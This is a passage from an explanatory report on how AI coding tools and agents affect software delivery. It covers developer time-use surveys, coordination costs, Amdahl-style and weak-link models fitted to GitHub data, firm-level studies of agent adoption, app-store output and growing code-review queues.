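3. Faster authoring cannot stand in for the other steps.
4. Delivery time therefore now consists mostly of coordination and requirements.

### What developers do all week

Surveys of developers support the claim that writing code is a small part of the work. The 11% that Kumar and colleagues found at Microsoft in 2024 is at the low end. The usual baseline is an earlier survey of 5,971 Microsoft developers by Meyer and colleagues. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) takes its figure for coding, 15% of working time, from that survey. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) gives the figures for a typical day as 17% for coding and 15% for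 meetings.

During the pandemic, developers working from home spent 8% of their time in meetings in one survey round and 10% in a later one, well below the Microsoft figure. But coding took 18% and then 20% of their time, which was not significantly more than before. They spent more time than the Microsoft developers on testing, specifications and documentation, so they may have replaced some conversation with writing. However, the two groups were different people at different employers, and all the figures are self-reported.

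The same surveys give much weaker support to the idea that everything except coding is coordination. Kumar and colleagues found that communication and code review together took about 17% of the week. The five largest activities, including coding, added up to only 43%. The rest went to tasks like writing tests, security work, customer tickets and setting up tools, many of which one person can do alone.

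Surveys that ask about meetings probably undercount coordination, though. In *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020), developers and testers reported spending about two hours a day in meetings, including unscheduled meetings and ad hoc conversations. Everyone except managers said they spent more time on unplanned coordination than on planned coordination.

Developers do feel that communication gets in the way of their work. Developers in Kumar and colleagues' survey wanted to spend about 20% of their time coding and 15% designing systems. The more their time on communication exceeded what they wanted, the less productive they rated their week. Extra time on code review had no clear link with their ratings. The survey can't show whether the extra communication made their weeks less productive or was itself a result of weeks that were going badly.

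Time-use surveys mostly miss waiting, because people do other work while they wait. Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, offers a rule of thumb in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026). A simple bug fix takes 30 minutes to write and five hours to get through a colleague's review. It takes about a week if the company's architects must first approve a design, and about a quarter if another team has to schedule it. If an agent writes the fix in 3 minutes, the time until it has been reviewed falls by 8%, from 330 minutes to 303.

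Pennarun offers no data and knows of no theory behind the factor of ten. The saving depends heavily on that factor. If the review took only as long as the fix, the same agent would cut the total by 45%. Even with a much smaller factor, coordination could account for most of the calendar time at a large company while using a modest share of paid hours. Whether coordination is the main cost then depends on what the company loses by being late.

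### What faster coding can replace

The idea that AI mainly speeds up writing code was close to true of autocomplete but fits current tools less well. In the Google Cloud survey cited in *Knowledge Activation*, developers spent a median of two hours a day working with AI. That is a larger share of the day than coding took in the surveys above, so either working with AI has increased the time spent on coding or people are using it for much else. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Dear Diary*, ran a randomised trial at a large software company, where developers also kept diaries for three weeks. Besides coding, the developers used AI in place of web searches and to come up with ideas.

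Writing code faster may also substitute for some of the other work. Economists call inputs complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. Code and security approval are complements, because no amount of code replaces an approval. Requirements are a less clear case. Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that the gaps and contradictions in people's ideas become clear only when they try to carry them out. *No Silver Bullet* lists rapid prototyping among the few promising ways to address software's essential difficulty, since clients cannot say exactly what they want before they have tried a few versions.

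With AI, those versions take little work to build. The invoicing company could build both spreadsheet layouts in a morning and send them to three customers, instead of holding a meeting about which one customers would prefer. Pennarun suggests another way to reduce coordination by writing more code, which is to split a large module in two so that two small teams rarely need to consult each other.

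This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Trying out two layouts can show which one is clearer, but someone with the authority to do so still has to decide who is allowed to download a customer's financial records.

### Two studies of coordination after Copilot

Two studies of open-source developers, whose work on GitHub is public, have looked at whether AI changes coordination itself. They point in different directions.

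Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, compared 4,491 projects where some developers used Copilot with 3,146 where none did. Their data cover 2021 and 2022, when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool. GitHub gave them the monthly share of each project's developers who used Copilot. For each project that adopted it, they used the other projects to estimate what would have happened without it.

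Projects with Copilot merged 5.9% more pull requests. About 3.4% more developers got code merged, and each of them got 2.1% more merged. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 8%, which would add about six hours to a three-day wait, the median before Copilot. Each merged pull request received 6.5% more comments, and the discussion covered more topics and went through more rounds. Most of the increase in comments came from people commenting more, and only a little from more people joining in.

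The core developers who run the projects completed more reviews than before, so they had not neglected reviewing in favour of their own code. The delay grew more for occasional contributors, who know a project less well and whose code probably needs more explaining. The number of bugs reported per merged pull request didn't change, so there was no sign that the longer discussions improved the software.

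The delay cancelled only part of the gain. Projects with Copilot still merged 3.5% more pull requests within a day and 5.1% more within ten days. Song and colleagues could not assign Copilot at random, and a busy project may attract both Copilot users and debate. They tried to correct for this by predicting adoption from whether developers' past collaborators on other projects had taken up the tool, and the results kept the same direction. They measured coordination by elapsed time, so an 8% rise doesn't mean that anyone spent 8% more hours on it.

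Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied individual developers. GitHub gave free Copilot access to developers of its most popular projects, which created a cut-off. Developers just above and just below it should be much alike except for that access, so a difference in how they work afterwards is good evidence of the tool's effect. The setting suited the question because open-source developers often spend more time on project management than they would like, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond Productivity*.

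Developers with access to Copilot shifted towards coding and away from project management. They worked more on their own and less with others, and they spent more of their effort trying new things. The shift was larger among less able developers. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies in knowledge work. If one person can find an answer without asking a colleague, both save time.

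Both results can be true. Hoffmann and colleagues measured how individuals divided their activity, and Song and colleagues measured how long a project took to accept a change. A developer who writes more code and manages less has a lighter load, but each extra pull request gives someone else something to read and discuss, so the coordination the developer saves may become a colleague's work. The findings on maintainers are in some tension, since maintainers did less project management in one study and more reviews in the other, though a smaller share of someone's activity can still be a larger amount.

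Neither study settles how agents affect coordination inside a company, because both looked at developers who worked in public, many as volunteers, with no manager to press reviewers to work faster. Research on teams outside software is also divided. Song and colleagues cite one study in which AI failed to improve coordination because it produced too many different ideas to agree on, and another in which it helped people from different disciplines understand each other.

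### Fewer people, or better-informed ones

One reply accepts that coordination is expensive but argues that AI will reduce it by reducing the number of people. If five developers with agents can do the work of ten, the number of pairs who might need to coordinate falls from 45 to 10. Each pair may have twice as much to discuss because each developer makes twice as many changes, but the total still falls by more than half. Pennarun similarly expects small startups to do especially well because they have fewer layers of approval to begin with.

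Agents also need someone to keep them informed. In *The Conductor Developer*, Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an engineer who regularly runs eight agents at once. Laycock has heard of people running ten or twelve, beyond which the person becomes the limit, and compares the work to an executive's, with constant switching between unfinished matters. If each agent deals only with the developer, eight agents need eight lines of communication, compared with 36 among nine people. But the developer then has to integrate all the work alone, a task colleagues would have shared.

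A smaller development team still has to coordinate the invoicing feature with a product manager, a tester, the support staff and the customers. If most of the delay comes from another department, having fewer developers won't shorten it.

The other reply is that agents can take over coordination work, by summarising a long discussion, answering a newcomer's questions about the code or carrying the reasons for a decision from one task to the next. This would reduce the training time in Brooks's example, because the experienced developer would spend less than a month on it. But much of what people know about a project isn't written anywhere. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* argues that an experienced worker would need millions of words to write it down and would still leave out things they had never consciously thought about. METR also found that unwritten knowledge was one of the causes of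 the slowdown in its first trial.

Agents are better suited to helping people share information than to helping them agree. A good summary can replace a status meeting. If finance and sales want different things from the spreadsheet, a summary makes the conflict clearer, but somebody still has to give way.

### Which projects the argument fits

Brooks estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* that turning a program written for private use into a product triples the effort, and that making it work as part of a larger system triples it again. A private program that takes ten hours to write would therefore take 90 hours as part of a commercial system. An AI that did those ten hours of work would save all of the work on the private program but only 11% of the work on the commercial version.

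The argument fails for a private tool, because writing the code is most of the work and the user knows what they want. The internal page showing who downloads the spreadsheet is close to a private tool, as long as nobody else begins to rely on it.

A developer working alone on a product for others has no colleagues to coordinate with, but still has to settle requirements and check code. *Party of One for Code Review* describes such a case, in which an agent produces code faster than any person can review it. Writing code is no longer the bottleneck there, but coordination hasn't replaced it.

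Coordination takes little effort in a small team with one product, and people can often try something instead of discussing it. Writing code faster should therefore shorten delivery times noticeably, until customers' ability to say what they want becomes the limit.

The argument fits best at a large company with an established product, where a change affects several teams and needs approval from people with other priorities. Writing code takes a small share of the working hours there, and an even smaller share of the time from start to finish. But the time-use surveys don't show that coordination takes most of the paid hours, because testing, security and support take a large part of them. Agents could speed up much of the testing, security and support work without requiring people to reach agreement.

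## How gains in coding pass through to finished software

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that when one part of a computation is sped up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can get. His reasoning applies to any job whose steps are all necessary. If a tool makes a share p of the work k times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast.

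In the invoicing example, authoring takes 30 of the 100 hours, so p is 0.3. Doubling the speed of authoring makes the whole job 1.18 times as fast, and making authoring ten times as fast makes the job 1.37 times as fast. Even infinitely fast authoring would give a speed-up of only 1.43, which is 100 hours divided by the 70 that remain. If coding takes 11% of the work, as in the Microsoft survey, the limit is 1.12. A tool that halved the other 70 hours and left authoring unchanged would give a larger speed-up than any of these, 1.54.

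Amdahl's law assumes that the steps other than coding take as long as before. The gain is smaller if reviewers need more time for AI-written code, and larger if a quick prototype replaces a meeting. The law also assumes that people put the hours they save into the next piece of work and divide them among all its steps.

### Weak links

Economists make a similar argument about whole economies, that in many kinds of production one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. Michael Kremer named this argument in 1993 after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In software, a spreadsheet export with flawless code does more harm than good if it shows one customer another customer's invoices.

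*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this "weak link" idea to AI. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones's formula for the limit has the same form as Amdahl's. Fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending raises output by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s). When s is 0.3, the limit is again 1.43. If software made up 2% of an economy, unlimited free software would make that economy only about 2% richer.

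According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. Weak links delay the gains, because growth doesn't speed up much until most of the links are automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Productivity in a task therefore grows faster once machines take it over from people.

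### A model with six steps

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link idea to the making of a single piece of software. Their model has six steps: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects (which they count as repositories, the separate code bases a developer works on) and releases. Above the first step, each step combines the output of the step below with effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions:

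output = [α × (output of the step below)^ρ + (1 − α) × (effort)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1. When σ is close to 0, a step needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so doubling the code with the same amount of review adds almost no output. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough code can make up for a shortage of effort.

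The model includes AI as part of the effort. AI can make each hour of a person's work more productive, as autocomplete does for writing code. It can also produce output itself, which counts only once a person has checked it. If an agent opens 40 pull requests in a week and the developer has time to check 25, only those 25 count.

Now suppose a tool multiplies the output of one step by A, while people put the same effort as before into the next step. The output of the next step then rises by a factor of

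[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The pass-through, θ, measures how strongly a step's output responds to the input it receives from the step below. If θ is 0.75, a 1% increase in that input raises the step's output by about 0.75%. θ is not a share of working time, so it has no direct connection with the 30 hours of authoring. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of k. A lower σ tightens the limit on the step's gain, and a σ of 1 or more removes it.

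Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later steps constant because their model has no simple solution otherwise. But developers can use the hours they save on writing code to review it. Unlike Amdahl's law, the pass-through formula doesn't allow for this.

### Working the model through for autocomplete

Autocomplete is the cleanest test of the model because it acts only on the first step. Developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 were changing 228% more lines of code 21 to 30 weeks later, relative to their matched controls. Demirer and colleagues started from that gain and found that θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25 best reproduced the gains at the five later steps.

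With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. Raising 3.28 to the power −3 gives 0.028. Multiplying by 0.75 and adding 0.25 gives 0.271, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, a predicted gain of 54% in files. Putting each result back into the formula gives predicted gains of 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in repositories and 9% in releases. The observed gains were 51% in files, 36% in commits, 11% in pull requests, 14% in repositories and 10% in releases.

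Most of the loss occurs at the first step, where the gain falls from 228% to about 54%, as is typical of complements. Complementarity also limits the possible gain. As A grows, A^−3 approaches zero, which leaves 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, so even unlimited lines of code would raise the number of files by at most 59%. That gain would shrink to 9.5% by the time it reached releases, compared with the 9.1% that the model already predicts for the Copilot of 2022. If the fitted values are right, improving a tool that only writes lines of code could add almost nothing to releases after that first version.

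When a tool helps at a later step, its gains have fewer steps left to pass through before release. With the same values, directly doubling the number of pull requests would raise releases by 25%.

### What happened with agents

The table compares the observed gains with the model's predictions. The last column shows the predicted gain for agents if they only wrote lines of code. This prediction is the same for both kinds of agent because both increase the number of lines so much that the predicted gains are close to the ceiling.

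| Increase, 21–30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete, observed | Autocomplete, model | Synchronous agents, observed | Asynchronous agents, observed | Agents, model, lines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% | 658% | (starting point) |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 52% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 34% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 72% | 20% |
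| Repositories | 14% | 13% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | no estimate | 9% |

The synchronous agent figures cover work that developers submitted themselves, and the asynchronous agent figures cover pull requests that an agent opened. Each figure is a percentage of the developer's output before adopting the tool. The study's main result comes from adding the commit figures across the columns. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and synchronous agents, and 180% with all three tools. The release figures add up to a 30% rise. These sums combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents in 2025, so they assume that the gains from each tool add together.

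Gains from synchronous agents in files, commits and pull requests were about three times what the model predicts. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the help these agents give beyond writing lines of code. Gains from asynchronous agents matched the prediction for commits but far exceeded it for pull requests, which these agents open themselves.

The model predicts more accurately if the calculation starts at pull requests, where the agents stop helping. With the same θ and σ, the observed 65% gain in pull requests implies 34% more repositories and 21% more releases, compared with the 26% and 20% that Demirer and colleagues observed. Two numbers are a weak test, but they come from different tools and developers than those used to fit the model.

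The 20% gain in releases is an average of very different results: 29% for Claude Code, 38% for GitHub's asynchronous agent, 1% for GitHub's synchronous agent and zero for Codex. These figures don't rank the tools, because different kinds of people adopt each one, but they show that some large groups of adopters produced much more code with no measurable increase in releases. The average also includes whatever asynchronous agents contributed, because a release can't be split between a person and an agent, so their contribution has no separate release figure.

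The gains in commits grew as the models improved. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect fell and levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. Copilot's autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the period studied, showed no such rise. The activity data end in early 2026, so they don't cover models released since. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks at the later steps.

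Activity across GitHub is consistent with this pattern. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of commits to public code. Since the start of 2025, merged pull requests and new repositories have both grown faster than their earlier trends. Pull requests, which come earlier in the process of producing software, have sped up more.

### How much the estimates can bear

Demirer and colleagues used two products without AI to check whether busy periods explained the gains. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. After the first weeks, commits settled 14% above their earlier level for GitHub Pro, which is within the margin of error, and 23% above it for Docker. Even if busy periods caused the entire Docker increase, agents would still have raised commits by 86%.

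The comparison is less reassuring for releases. Docker adopters made 12% more releases, a larger increase than for autocomplete adopters, and they also touched more files and opened more pull requests. Subtracting the Docker effect from the 20% increase for agents would leave 8%. That probably subtracts too much, because Docker may make developers more productive, and people who adopted it in 2025 may also have been using AI.

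A bigger problem for the model is that gains narrow in a similar way for the products without AI. Lines of code rose by about 180% for both, although the GitHub Pro figure is very imprecise, and the gains at later steps were far smaller. Some of the narrowing from lines to releases may therefore come from how a busy period affects each measure, rather than from a limit on human effort.

Releases are also rare. The researchers measured each developer's change as a percentage of their earlier output, so they had to drop anyone with no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. This left about a quarter of the autocomplete adopters and about 12% of the agent adopters. The release figures therefore omit developers who shipped their first product thanks to an agent. The release gain built up slowly over the 30 weeks, so part of it may have come after the study's window.

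All the main figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, which is different from the percentage change in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. Less active developers did gain much more from synchronous agents, with commits rising by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active. Agents made no measurable difference to releases among the tenth of developers who had been releasing most often. If the most active developers produce most of the software people rely on, total output has risen by less than the averages suggest.

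The study covers only public code. Internal GitHub data for November 2025 show that 24% of the people using its asynchronous agent could be identified from public activity. The researchers saw most of those people's work, because 73% of their use of the agent was public. The study provides much less evidence about software that companies write for themselves or keep private. Evidence on that software comes from records such as Microsoft's, which mostly stop at pull requests. The 11% gain in pull requests from autocomplete is less than half the gain Cui and colleagues found in their company experiments with the same tool, though it lies within their wide margin of error.

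Release counts also don't measure how much is in each release, which can fix one spelling mistake or contain a year's work. If a team keeps publishing every month but puts twice as much into each version, the count shows no gain. Demirer and colleagues checked for a related distortion, in which AI leads developers to split their work into smaller commits, and found that lines per commit had not fallen. They had no direct measure of software quality and could only infer it from how much people used new apps.

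### More apps, no more use

To see whether the extra software reaches users, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data on four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. They counted new products each month, excluding those from large platform owners such as Apple and Google. For the first three stores, they also tracked how much people used each month's new products in the products' first three months. They measured use by downloads or users on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, and by the number of ratings on the App Store, which reports neither.

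Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, but that growth began in 2024, before agents were common. The number of new apps on Google Play fell for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge.

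Use of new products did not rise. Ratings of new Apple apps and downloads of new Android apps were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and use of new Chrome extensions kept declining. The share of new products that found almost no audience rose. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% at the start of 2025 to 86% later. The share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

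Later figures from Apple's store show the same pattern. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that new apps doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose by only 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, gives the counts as about 600,000 new apps in all of 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026.

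Flat use has two possible explanations. One is that the extra apps aren't very good. AI makes it easy to publish an app, but testing it, polishing it and adapting it to what customers want still take human work. Easier publication may also attract projects that people wouldn't have thought worth finishing before. The other explanation is that people have limited attention. An app can be as good as earlier ones and still go unnoticed, because search results and recommendations have to cover twice as many. Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

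If the extra apps are unfinished work, a usable app may cost almost as much to make as it did before. If they are good but nobody finds them, making a usable app has become cheaper, and customers are now the scarce resource. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as having testers try a random sample of new apps from before and after 2025.

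Total use can also miss benefits, because someone who switches to an app that suits them better may spend no more time on apps than before. The growing share of new apps that attract almost no one isn't enough to rule this out, though Demirer and colleagues argue that it is. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third, and those apps may serve small groups of people well. Amazon's bookstore may be a precedent. Reimers and Waldfogel, whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found that a large number of AI-written books, each with few readers, added up to a real gain for readers.

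Software that people build only for themselves does not appear in any of these stores. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), neither its own study of AI-built alternatives to commercial products nor the study by Demirer and colleagues directly measures customers who cancel a subscription after building a replacement.

### What the fitted elasticity can show

The value of 0.25 for σ summarises how quickly the autocomplete gains faded, and the pattern of fading supports a value below 1. If σ were 1, every step would keep the same fraction of the gain, measured in logarithms. The best fit with σ fixed at 1 has θ at about 0.44 and predicts 5% more repositories and 2% more releases, compared with the 14% and 10% observed. A low σ fits better because it allows the gain to drop steeply at first and gently afterwards.

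But the fit uses two parameters to match five numbers, some of them imprecise. The 10% gain in releases has a standard error of 4 points. The gain in repositories was slightly larger than the gain in pull requests. That can't happen in the model if a tool only writes lines, but the difference is within the margin of error. The steep initial drop also depends on the count of lines, the most erratic measure, which rose by 180% for products with no AI in them. If busy periods inflated that count for autocomplete too, the true drop was smaller and σ is probably higher.

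This matters because the ceiling depends heavily on σ. With θ at 0.75, unlimited output at one step can multiply output at the next by at most 1.59 if σ is 0.25, 4 if σ is 0.5, and 64 if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1, there is no ceiling. The data support the claim that gains shrink on the way to a release much better than they support any particular ceiling.

The assumption that effort stays constant could bias the estimate in the other direction. If developers put some of the time they saved into later steps, part of the gain in releases came from those extra hours, and code is an even poorer substitute for human effort than 0.25 implies. Demirer and colleagues did not observe hours worked, and they describe the exercise as suggestive evidence, not as identification of how software production works.

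The fit also assumes that θ and σ are the same at every step, so it can't show whether most of the gain disappears in review, testing or deciding what to release. Finding that out requires records of how long work takes and how long it waits at each step inside a company, starting with review.

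## Code review as the limiting step

Most companies want a colleague to approve a pull request before anyone merges it. Review takes only 8 of the 100 hours in the invoicing company's spreadsheet feature, but it can hold up the other 92 because every change has to wait for one of the few people who know the code well enough to review it. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering at Anthropic, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code rarely slows her team down any more. According to an article from the publisher O'Reilly, she named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks.

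### What review is for

The most obvious purpose of review is to find defects. The reviewer of the spreadsheet feature might notice that the download ignores the rule about who may see an invoice, a defect the author missed because all the tests ran with an administrator's account. Review also spreads knowledge, because afterwards two people understand the export code and the company can cope if one leaves.

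Companies also use review to establish who is responsible for a change. An approval records that someone other than the author judged the change fit to merge, and some companies limit who may approve. A junior engineer interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), said that only one senior colleague could approve changes on the project and looked at the junior's work about once a week. According to *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, the same engineer described new rules, introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages, that required senior approval for AI-generated code.

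The purposes of code review need very different amounts of attention. Approving a change without reading it settles who is responsible, but it finds no defects and teaches nobody how the code works. An automated reviewer may find defects, but colleagues still don't learn the code. A company can therefore approve every change and still lose much of the benefit of review.

### Why queues grow faster than workloads

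Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and receives 6. If the changes arrived at regular intervals and all took equally long to read, none would ever wait. In practice they arrive in bunches and some take far longer than others, so a queue forms. The simplest model of a queue assumes one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, reading times that vary at random, and a rule of first come, first served. The average time a change spends with the reviewer, including the reading itself, is then

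time in days = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time per change | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.25 days | 1.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |

For a reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day, going from 6 a day to 9 adds half to the workload but makes each change take four times as long to get through review, because only spare capacity can clear a backlog. If a bad morning leaves five extra changes, a reviewer who receives 6 a day has room for four more and catches up in a day and a quarter. At 9 a day there is room for only one more, and catching up takes five working days.

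If 10 or more changes arrive each day, the queue never reaches a steady length. With 12 a day, it grows by two a day, and after a month of 20 working days the reviewer has 40 changes waiting.

Reviewers can get through more code by taking time from their own coding, asking others to help, or reading less carefully. But unfinished work does seem to be piling up. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes this pattern in more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells such runs. On feature branches, where developers keep work they haven't merged yet, the number of runs active on a typical day had risen 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering correspondingly faster.

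### Hundreds of firms adopt agents

Chen and Stratton got their data from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineers' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, including GitHub, issue tracker and calendar activity, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They argue that when a firm adopted the tools depended largely on how long it took over security checks, legal approval and pilots, which probably had little to do with how fast it was growing. This argument is more plausible for firms that adopted a few months apart than for those that never did.

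The earlier AI assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who didn't use the tools, so they should be lower than the gains among users.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which teams close once the code is running in the live product, and resolved epics, which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in output, so at most about half of the gain in pull requests reached finished issues. To check whether each issue had become a bigger job, which the count would miss, the researchers used machine learning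 to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change in the average.

The delay occurred in review. According to Pipeline Mag, the average review time rose 49% and the number of comments per pull request rose 35%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The pull requests were no larger. The share of workers who did any reviewing also rose, by 14%.

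Chen and Stratton detected no effect on employment either. They counted total staff from LinkedIn profiles and engineers from activity on Jellyfish. Their estimates rule out an average fall of more than 2.9% in total staff after firms adopted agents. For engineers, they rule out only falls of more than 13.8%, so an average cut of one engineer in ten would still be consistent with the data.

A revision dated 14 November 2026 extends the data to August 2026 and changes some of these findings. Its sample is 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the new estimates.

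| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | not significant; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the upper limit in the August version, so it now seems more likely that agents add some finished work. The gain in resolved issues is slightly more than a third of the gain in pull requests. The estimate may have changed because the agents are newer, the firms have used them for longer, or the set of firms is different.

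Woodruff also reports that the labor firms devoted to coding fell by an estimated 22.7%, while the labor they devoted to review rose by 43.4%. If those figures are changes in hours, they give a rough estimate of how much of the time saved on authoring is lost to extra review in the invoicing example, where authoring takes 30 hours and review takes 8. If firms finished no more issues than before, authoring would fall by 6.8 hours and review would grow by 3.5, cancelling about half of the saving. If they finished 13.7% more, the labor would be spread over more features, so authoring would fall by 9.6 hours per feature and review would grow by 2.1, cancelling about a fifth.

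Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it unread, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff adds that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to outages, which the data don't include.

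### One company doubles its pull requests

By contrast, the company that He and colleagues studied sells online software to businesses, has several hundred engineers, and puts no limit on their use of commercial AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to reach the doubling target. The researchers had records from January 2024 to April 2026 and based their estimates on the 564 developers, out of 802, who were active in at least three of those months.

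The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Little changed at first, and the total came close to doubling only in that last month. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI. The quarter who used it most heavily roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be partly a result of high productivity, so He and colleagues treat this pattern as descriptive.

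Their main estimate compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, which removes anything that affected the whole company equally. At the level of use in April 2026, AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 across all developers at once, and may or may not be due to AI, for example through better models or AI reviewers. They conclude that AI multiplied the company's throughput by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who hadn't yet started, give an average gain of 14% to 18% that isn't clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

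The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work. At the April 2026 level of use, AI roughly doubled the number of pull requests that added features and multiplied the number that fixed bugs by 2.6. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not check whether more pull requests meant more finished software.

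The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more people writing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% before the change to 68% by the end, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

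The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025, peaked at about 66 hours, and then fell. Among pull requests that got a written human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Careful review was no faster than before the surge, but the company was sending a smaller share of its changes through it.

The usual signs of declining quality did not appear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones was flat or slightly lower, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss outages and problems that appear months later, so He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

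### Who reviews the agents' changes on GitHub

On public GitHub projects, people review even fewer of the changes that agents write. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that had one, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. People therefore left a recorded review on about one in six of all the pull requests. The share that a person looked at must be higher, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

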